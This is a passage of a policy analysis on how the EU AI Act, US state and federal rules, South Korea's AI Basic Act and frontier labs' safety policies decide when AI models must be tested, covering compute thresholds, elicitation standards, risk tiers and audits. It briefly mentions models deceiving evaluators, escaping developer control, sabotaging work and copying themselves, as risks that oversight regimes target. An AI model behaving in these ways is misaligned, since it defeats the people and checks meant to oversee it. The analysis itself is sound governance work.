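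If the company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is instead a third of 10²⁵, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same fine-tuning, with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would then make the company a provider. So a developer that keeps its compute secret may bring more of its customers under the Act.

The Commission says it uses a proportion because the same amount of new data takes more compute to process in a large model than in a small one, so a fixed limit would be stricter for modifiers of large models. But a proportion of compute is a poor measure of what the modifier has achieved. The reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1-Zero greatly improved the model's maths with only 3.75% as many chip-hours as pre-training. An outside company could do about nine times as much before reaching the limit.

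The one-third rule is only an indicator, so the Commission could still treat a smaller modification as significant. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach the threshold today and says the rule is mainly meant for the future.

### From compute to elicited capability

Article 55 (Future of Life Institute, *AI Act Documents*) requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and other attacks.

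*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to meet these requirements. Companies can sign the code or show by other means that they comply. Those that don't sign should expect more requests for information, and the Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the code's.

For a company that signs the code and plans a training run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the main steps are:

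| When | What the company does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before pre-training | Estimates the compute and notifies the Commission | Act and guidelines |
| Within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before release | Confirms the framework that describes how it manages risk | Code |
| During development | Runs lighter tests at trigger points | Code |
| Before release | Carries out a full risk assessment, including model evaluations | Act, with timing from the code |
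| By the release date | Gives the AI Office a report on the model | Code |
| At least every six months after release | Updates the report if the model is among its most capable | Code |

The company chooses the trigger points and has to justify them. It might run automated hacking and biology tests each time the compute quadruples, after reinforcement learning, and before giving staff wider access. These tests don't have to meet the code's full standards, but if the results are worrying, the company has to test more thoroughly or start a full assessment early. Compute determines which models enter the first stage of this process.

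In a full assessment, the company identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and starts again. The analysis must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties, so a company that ran only a fixed list of benchmarks would not comply.

The elicitation standard applies at this stage. Testers must use methods that are at least state of the art to avoid underestimating the model or being deceived by it. Their effort must match what potential misusers could do and how the company expects people to use the model. The Future of Life Institute says testers may need to adapt, for example, run-time compute, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompts. In 2025 it found that company reports included cyber tests with flexible token limits and weapons-related tests that allowed five attempts.

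The standard does not specify a number of tokens or attempts. This leaves room for new methods, but two companies could follow the standard in good faith and get very different results. The required report to the AI Office limits this freedom somewhat, because officials can question the choices they see in it, such as stopping a hacking test at two million tokens. In the report, companies must explain how testers elicited the model's abilities, include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model.

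The company must include any reports from independent evaluators or justify not having used any. After release, it must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that are no riskier than one the company has already assessed are exempt.

### Tiers, margins and forecasts

Companies that sign the code must define risk tiers for each major risk, based on the model's capabilities. A company might set one tier at giving useful advice on a known cyberattack and the next at breaking into a hardened network without help. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached.

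The company must also add a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, improvements after the tests and safeguards that people get around. It therefore chooses both the dangerous level T and the margin m in the formula for an elicitation trigger, s ≥ T − m. The AI Office sees the reasons for these choices, but CSET points out that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it can't release the model until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. It may also have to restrict or withdraw a model that is already on the market. What happens to the model therefore depends on the test results, not on the compute figure that triggered the tests.

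For each risk with tiers, the company has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it has to include the assumptions behind it. Companies can pool their forecasts.

Such a forecast could give the AI Office months of warning, and it costs little compared with testing. But even AISI, which designed Zero Energy, did not foresee how soon a model would solve it. A company predicting its own next tier knows its training plans better, but it would also struggle to forecast success on a task when no model has yet begun to succeed at it. The forecasts will be more useful if the AI Office compares them with the results and asks companies that are often late to use wider margins.

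### Similar models and changed models

Companies often release several sizes of model at once, and the code reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the company has already assessed. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, uses Anthropic's models as an example. If Anthropic shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and gives Sonnet and Haiku similar protections, it has little extra to do for the smaller two.

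This lets testers spend their time on the model most likely to be dangerous. However, a smaller model may be better at one particular thing, for instance because its developer fine-tuned it on source code. The code of practice partly addresses this risk by requiring a justification in the report. To qualify for the exemption from six-monthly updates, a model must also be similarly safe for every risk the company has identified, not just on average.

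Under the code, changes to a model such as further post-training, new tools or more run-time compute can require another full assessment. If the company makes the change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before giving customers the changed version. Major new evaluation methods are also a reason to update the report, because they may reveal abilities that earlier tests missed.

These provisions cover much of what a compute threshold leaves out, but only for models already in the category. A company with a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP has to reassess it after adding a powerful scaffold, while a company with an equally capable model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP can add the same scaffold without notifying anyone, unless the Commission has designated the model.

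### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, require protective measures and order a provider to recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

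The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed parts of the Act in July 2026 but kept the compute threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the law firm Steptoe, it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as safety components in regulated products, but did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models. It also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can therefore oversee both the model and the product built on it, which is useful when much of the product's ability comes from tools and scaffolds.

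### The dispute over 10²⁵

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 2023 threshold. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed it in the following months, and the chairs of the code's safety chapter had already warned that hundreds would within a few years. The European Commission, by contrast, describes the safety chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers of the most advanced models.

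Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold and add benchmarks without a new law, through a delegated act, which is a legal measure that updates details of existing legislation. The Commission has also mentioned introducing additional thresholds and has commissioned advice on the subject. The Joint Research Centre's October 2025 collection includes a study of training compute thresholds as well as the work on benchmarks and user numbers, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to an update.

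According to the FAR.AI talk, the chairs have publicly suggested raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. This would spare many developers whose models are no longer near the frontier and let the AI Office concentrate on fewer companies. The chairs also proposed thresholds based on capability and a faster way to contest the presumption.

Raising the compute threshold alone would be a mistake on current evidence. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the Act would no longer presume that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models pose systemic risk, although some of them advanced the frontier. Their capabilities would still bring them under Article 51, but Anthropic would no longer have to notify the Commission about them. Adding a benchmark at the same time could keep such models in scope. A faster way to contest the presumption would help developers of weaker models without changing the threshold.

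LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises MLex's report on an internal note, lists a review of the compute threshold as a Commission priority for 2026 and work on the systemic-risk criteria as a task that can wait. If the Commission keeps to that order, it could raise the threshold before it improves the criteria for designating the capable models that would then fall below it.

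## What American and Korean law uses

The EU requires developers to test models above a compute threshold. California, New York and Illinois set a compute threshold ten times as high, and their laws mainly require developers to publish documents and report incidents. The US federal government now uses a secret benchmark of hacking ability, and developers take part voluntarily.

| Instrument | Trigger | What it requires | Duty to test? | Status in December 2026 |
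|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Notify the government and hand over any red-teaming results | No | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish reports and a risk framework, report incidents | Only tests that the developer has promised | In force |
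| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar to California, plus a disclosure statement | Same as California | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | Same as California | Similar to California, plus a yearly outside audit | Same as California; the audit checks compliance | Starts in 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | No figure proposed | Independent testing at every stage | Yes | Proposal |
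| US Executive Order 14409 | A secret level of hacking ability | Nothing; developers may offer early access | No | In force |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ FLOP, plus conditions on technology and risk | Assess and reduce risks, and report the results | Risk assessment, but no specified tests | In force |

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed this order in October 2023. It covered "dual-use foundation models", which it defined partly by ability. A model had to perform very well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. Officials could not apply that definition without testing, so the order gave compute figures to use until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. The general figure was 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations (calculations on whole or decimal numbers).

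The order also required companies to report any large computing cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. The government could therefore learn which companies were able to train a model above the threshold, even if they had not announced one.

Developers of covered models had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and the results of any red-teaming. As Heim and Koessler noted, this pressured companies to test but did not require it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislatures kept its threshold of 10²⁶.

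### Who and what SB 53 covers

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of large models to assess, before release, whether a model could cause critical harm. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers models based on their size but requires much less of their developers.

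The text of *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, so it can know before the run that the law will apply.

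The law has two tiers. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each frontier model by its release | yes | yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | yes | yes |
| Publish a risk framework and follow it | no | yes |
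| Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results | no | yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | no | yes |

The basic facts include the release date, the languages a model supports and its intended uses. A start-up with $200 million in revenue could train a model using twice the threshold compute and publish only such facts, without assessing whether the model can help with a weapon.

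SB 53 also does not mention compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU's guidelines include. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training, 1.5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10²⁵ to generate training text with another model. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁶ under the EU's method. California's definition names only the first two items, which add up to 9.5 × 10²⁵, just below the state's threshold. A court could read "training" more broadly, but the text does not require that reading. Run-time compute does not count either.

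The definition of a frontier developer also seems to require that the company itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model will rarely be covered. The EU deals with such companies through its one-third rule.

The most serious gap concerns models from companies that the law already covers. SB 53's duties apply only to a developer's frontier models. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, for example, fall below the threshold, so SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish risk assessments for them, even if it has trained larger models. Anthropic publishes detailed reports on its models anyway, but another company in the same position could stop.

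### Does SB 53 require tests?

SB 53 sets no test of its own. A large developer's framework must describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour:

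- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- escape from the control of its developer or user

The law leaves the developer to decide which abilities would create such a risk and how to look for them.

However, the developer is legally required to follow the framework it publishes. Suppose one company promises to test hacking ability with 50 million tokens per attempt before every release, while another promises only that its staff will review benchmark scores. The first company breaks the law if it stops at 2 million tokens, but the second can comply without running any hacking tests. The law therefore gives companies a reason to make vague promises, although a company that publishes a weak framework has to defend it to customers, journalists and its own staff.

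Companies can also change what they have promised. They must publish the new framework and their reasons within 30 days of a material change, so a company could drop a test shortly before a release and explain the decision several weeks after it. CSET saw fixed risk levels as a protection against this kind of late loosening, and SB 53 protects against it only weakly.

By the time it releases a frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of the assessments it carried out under its framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Like the 2023 order, this requirement puts pressure on companies that have no assessments to report. The pressure is stronger than under the order because the public can read the summaries, except for parts the company removes to protect trade secrets or security.

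*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this approach on the grounds that companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, which government bodies can then check. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable argument against writing a particular benchmark or token budget into a statute, but it is less persuasive against a general duty to test, since the EU has one and leaves the methods to a code of practice that is easier to update.

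### Updating the definitions

From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The schedule appears in the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official listing of required reports.

The department has to consider whether a company could tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on all three. The department must also keep the definition focused on frontier models, which compute now does badly. A benchmark would help, but a company can't run one before training the model.

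The advice does not change the law by itself. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments to the bill replaced stronger provisions with recommendations to the legislature. An earlier version would have let the attorney general adjust who was covered and would have required outside audits from 2030.

California laws normally take effect in the January after they pass, so a change based on the first report would probably take effect in January 2028, 27 months after Newsom signed SB 53. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, it will fall almost fivefold over those 27 months. If it falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, it will fall by a factor of nearly 180. The legislature could act faster with an urgency bill, but that needs a two-thirds majority.

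Anthropic's recommended threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover many of the models that SB 53 now misses, but it would also cover more small developers. California's revenue tier would exempt those developers from the framework and the risk summaries, so any covered unnecessarily would often only have to publish a short web page and report incidents. A lower threshold makes more sense when the added duties are this limited.

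### New York: what the amendments removed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 with different triggers. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a model qualified if it took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs, or if its developer made it by distilling a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. The duties applied to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models.

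The distillation rule would have covered some models that a compute threshold alone misses. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $5 million bought about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the general threshold. The official text, published by the New York State Senate, described distillation as training a smaller model to have similar or equivalent capabilities to a larger one, so a large company that sold a small copy of its best model would have had to treat the copy as a frontier model too.

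The cost conditions had their own weakness, because chips get cheaper and a fixed sum therefore buys more compute every year. At the same 2024 prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, the same sum would buy about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. The effective compute threshold would have risen while better methods were making smaller models more capable.

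The amended act has neither the distillation rule nor the cost conditions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had agreed on changes with the legislature and signed them on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The changes brought the act into line with California's.

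The text from the New York State Senate (2026) uses the same 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue as SB 53. It also requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, without prescribing tests. It differs in several other ways:

- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.
- A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each risk-management topic. California asks only how it approaches them.
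- No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. It must renew the statement at least every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs.
- Universities are exempt when they do academic research.
- The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The disclosure statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. It resembles a licence, but it does not require a developer to show that its model is safe or that anybody has tested it.

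A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to carry out the act, and may consider further reporting or publication requirements. It could, for example, make companies describe their elicitation in more detail. The act does not expressly let the office change the compute threshold or require a particular test. The office will recommend updates to the act in yearly reports starting in 2028.

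### Illinois: auditing the developer

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor to check their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins confirms that the signed act applies to models above 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the other two states.

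Some duties under the Illinois law start on 1 January 2027, but large developers need no framework or audit until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the final vote, requires the auditor to have technical expertise in frontier AI safety and no financial interest in the developer. The developer has to provide all materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but may forbid copying or require the auditor to read them on its premises. The auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the requirements, where it departed from them, and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

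An auditor could therefore discover that a company promised 20 attempts at a hacking task and made only five. But suppose the company promised 20 attempts of 10 million tokens each and made them all. No model has completed a long attack like "The Last Ones" with so few tokens, so all 20 attempts could fail even if the model was capable of it. The company would still pass its audit, because the auditor checks whether the company met its obligations, not what the model can do at its best.

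Audits can still help catch the false or incomplete reports that regulators have to find on their own under SB 53. They also give companies a reason to write precise frameworks, since an auditor can't easily confirm compliance with a vague one. But a company could respond by promising less, and the act does not set a minimum amount of testing.

Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers will not build separate versions of their models for each state. That makes compliance simpler, but it also means that all three laws miss the same models, and each legislature would have to correct the threshold separately.

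### California's proposal for mandatory testing

California has since begun moving from disclosure towards testing. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reports that Newsom signed two bills on outside assessment in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. SB 813 provides for the state to designate independent organisations with expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. The news organisation CalMatters gives a deadline of 1 January 2028 for the state's work on selecting and regulating these organisations.

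Newsom also ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws, with advice from four outside experts. The results appeared on 18 November. In Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the main recommendations are that:

- the state, not the companies, should set baseline safety standards
- companies should undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment
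- the state should be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency
- the state should have the power to limit AI systems that design their own successors

The second recommendation would make testing mandatory and remove at least some of the developer's control over who does it. But the list of proposals contains no compute, revenue or benchmark threshold. It refers to standards for "all AI companies", while the announcement elsewhere refers to independent oversight of "powerful AI models".

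Those two phrases could lead to very different laws. Thousands of companies fine-tune models or build products on them, and California could not supply independent testers for them all. If the duty is limited to powerful models, legislators must decide how to recognise them. Because testing would begin during training, the trigger must work before a model is finished. Legislators could use training compute, or they could cover every new model from a developer whose earlier models scored highly on dangerous-capability tests. They could then use a benchmark to add models that the first trigger missed.

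The recommendations need legislation to take effect. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on it after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom has also asked Congress and the president to adopt the state's framework or treat it as a minimum.

The Assure Act, a California bill, would put outside safety auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, according to a December report (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Covering development would help with risks that arise before release. SB 53 mostly addresses those risks through summaries that developers write themselves.

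### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed this order on 2 June 2026. Its trigger is ability at cyberattacks, measured by a benchmark. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the following process:

1. Several agencies develop classified tests of advanced cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
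2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the definition. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

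The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set this up. A developer can decline to take part at any point. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval requirement for new models, and it does not require developers to run their own tests.

As a trigger, this is almost the reverse of SB 53. The NSA's tests measure a dangerous ability directly, so they could catch an efficient model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the three state laws don't cover. But they produce no result for a model that its developer never submits. California can fine a company that fails to meet its obligations under SB 53, although a model's compute doesn't show how dangerous it is.

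The trigger also covers only cyber dangers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that a model's status depends on its cyber capabilities. A model that could help build a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

Developers have some reasons to cooperate. The order asks agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A designation could therefore bring a company customers, and the company would have less reason to hide its model's abilities than under a costly testing duty. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, describes the order as a voluntary framework with mandatory implications. For instance, a company that wants government contracts may find it hard to refuse a request from the NSA.

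An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days with each model, according to Tom's Hardware. Thirty days is enough for many cyber tests. GPT-6 Astra typically took less than two days to break into Zero Energy, so testers could repeat such an attack many times and try several scaffolds. A longer period would matter more if the order covered biology, where the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues ran for eight weeks.

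### The argument over the secret threshold

The order does not publicly define "covered frontier model". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because the NSA's director controls both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. The order also gives no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a company that is turned down can't tell whether the decision was fair.

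Secrecy makes a hacking benchmark harder to game. Publishing the tests could reveal unknown flaws in real systems or show which attacks the government fears most. If the threshold were public, a developer would also know exactly how far to suppress a model's score.

Those are good reasons to hide the tasks, but weaker reasons to leave them unchecked. AISI published enough about its Zero Energy range for outsiders to learn that a router error had made the attack easier. If the NSA's benchmark contained a similar error, a developer might get a wrong designation and be unable to find out why. The public also can't tell how many models the government has examined or how often the threshold misses a dangerous one.

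As a compromise, the Federation proposes that research centres already working for the government under contract, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations independently. They have secure facilities, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Officials would still make the final decision, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners.

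This would add time and expense, as the Federation acknowledges, and a 30-day window leaves little room for delay. The centres could avoid most of the delay by checking the benchmark in advance and reviewing only disputed results for individual models. The proposal would make the trigger more reliable, but developers could still choose not to take part.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems whose cumulative training compute exceeds a level set by presidential decree, a regulation the government can change without amending the act. The decree sets the level at 10²⁶ FLOP and narrows the category further based on how advanced the system's technology is and how seriously its risks could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights.

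Companies responsible for such systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. They must also have a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and must submit the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

Article 32 comes closer to a testing duty than anything in the three American state laws, because a company has to assess its system's risks whether or not it has promised to. It still falls short of the EU's rules because it does not specifically require adversarial testing or set a standard for elicitation. A company could therefore base much of its assessment on documents and ordinary benchmark scores.

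The extra conditions can exclude a large system that is outdated or harmless, which reduces false alarms, but they can't reduce misses because a system must also meet the compute threshold. Article 32 doesn't cover a capable model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, however dangerous it is, although that is well above the EU's threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold because of its capabilities. The Korean government can lower its threshold by decree, while California's legislature would have to pass a new law to lower the state's.

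## What AI companies' own policies use

Some AI companies had rules for testing their own models before any of these laws existed. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, a month before the US executive order. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, describes such policies as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Unlike those laws, the current policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not make testing depend on a fixed amount of compute.

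These policies contain two kinds of trigger. The first requires the company to test a model, and the second is a test result that requires it to add safeguards. Anthropic moved one ability from the second kind to the first. Its 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024, the company made this ability a "checkpoint", which leads to more tests but not automatically to stronger safeguards, because it had decided that the ability, at the level it had chosen, did not call for them.

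### What starts testing, and what starts safeguards

The relevant versions at the end of 2026 are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Company and version | What starts testing or analysis | What result brings safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | A report every three to six months, or a new model that Anthropic judges significantly more capable | Crossing one of four thresholds |
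| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | A new frontier model, or a change that could plausibly take a model to a threshold | "High" before release, "Critical" during development too |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 (April 2026) | Checks throughout a model's life | Reaching a "critical capability level" |

Anthropic's policy specifies when the company must publish an analysis, which in turn requires testing. Its regular Risk Reports cover every released model and some that only staff use. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. It has 30 days to publish one for an internal model that poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research. Several small improvements can add up to a significant one, because the comparison is with models already analysed. But Anthropic decides what counts as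 significant, and the policy sets no numerical threshold.

Two of Anthropic's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new ones. The third concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, and the fourth concerns the automation of research. The sabotage threshold depends partly on how much people rely on a system and what it has access to, so a company could cross it by giving a model more access without changing the model itself.

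For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ a lot. For new types of weapon, for example, it recommends that the industry adopt safeguards that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat. Anthropic itself plans to apply at least its existing protections to a wider set of uses.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. The framework also covers distilled models and small updates if their abilities rise unexpectedly. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with the law, the Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds, so it could apply to an efficient model that SB 53 does not cover. Because OpenAI must still notice an unexpected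 rise in ability, it relies on inexpensive automated tests as a first stage.

Google DeepMind's policy defines a critical capability level as one at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the latest version's additional capability levels and its stronger security standard, which covers threats from insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. The commentary criticises the company for still relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

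METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies, and two of the smaller developers set simple numerical thresholds. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, said in 2024 that it would begin full dangerous-capability testing once a model scored above 50% on a coding benchmark. xAI's 2025 policy required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests before release. That threshold measures only how well the safeguards work and does not trigger testing.

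### The early rules: multiples of effective compute

At first, the three main companies all promised to retest their models after a set increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. OpenAI (2023) chose a factor of 2, Anthropic used 4, and Google DeepMind (2024) aimed for 6.

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it takes this many months to grow by a factor of m:

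t = 12 × ln m / ln g

To explain one of its thresholds, Anthropic gives an example where compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so their combined annual growth factor, g, is 9. If progress were twice as fast, g would be 9², or 81.

| Company | Multiple | Other condition for retesting | Months at 9× a year | Months at 81× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2× | A major algorithmic breakthrough | 3.8 | 1.9 |
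| Anthropic | 4× | Three months of post-training improvements, later six | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 6× | Three months of fine-tuning progress | 9.8 | 4.9 |

At the slower pace, Anthropic's six-month limit would usually trigger testing before its compute multiple did, but at the faster pace the limit would come too late and the multiple would matter more. Using both protected the company against misjudging either kind of progress.

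Anthropic's first policy also called for a safety buffer of 6×. Suppose a test shows that a model would need at least six times its effective compute to become dangerous. If the next test comes after a fourfold increase, the model would still need at least a further 1.5-fold increase to reach that point. The buffer works only if testers can estimate from a test result how much more compute would make a model dangerous, and Anthropic found that they couldn't.

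In October 2024 Anthropic listed the ways it had fallen short of its own rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In one field, the testers had not designed their evaluations to establish the 6× buffer. Anthropic considered the risk minimal, in part because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. It added that it might need quantitative predictions later.

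At the same time, Anthropic extended the time limit from three months to six, because the shorter limit had pushed teams to test often instead of testing well. It also dropped the buffer and the rule to spend 1% of compute on elicitation, saying that the science could not support a precise margin and that specific methods go out of date. Testers instead had to match the effort expected of real adversaries and informally estimate how much a model's capabilities would gain from further progress. The fourfold rule stayed in force until Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

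The other two companies dropped their multiples earlier. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) replaced its multiple with regular tests of how close a model is to a critical level. A model that reaches an "alert threshold" on these tests might reach the critical level before the next round, so the safety margin is now measured in test scores. OpenAI dropped its twofold rule that April. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a growing set of automated tests meant to keep up with more frequent model improvements.

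The case against the multiples is strong, because effective compute is hard to calculate for gains from post-training, scaffolds and run-time compute. But a number let people tell when a test was overdue. Anthropic could report being three days late because its policy contained a deadline, whereas the standard "significantly more capable" sets no date for testing. The fixed schedule for Risk Reports partly makes up for this, although a deadline for a report is looser than a deadline for testing each model.

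### A biology decision: Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released one new model under two names on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has strong biology and cyber safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2, which lets them do more in those fields.

Anthropic had treated the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower weapons threshold, which concerns known types of weapon. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people who have basic technical training, such as a science degree. It was unclear whether Mythos 5.2 had reached the higher threshold, CB-2.

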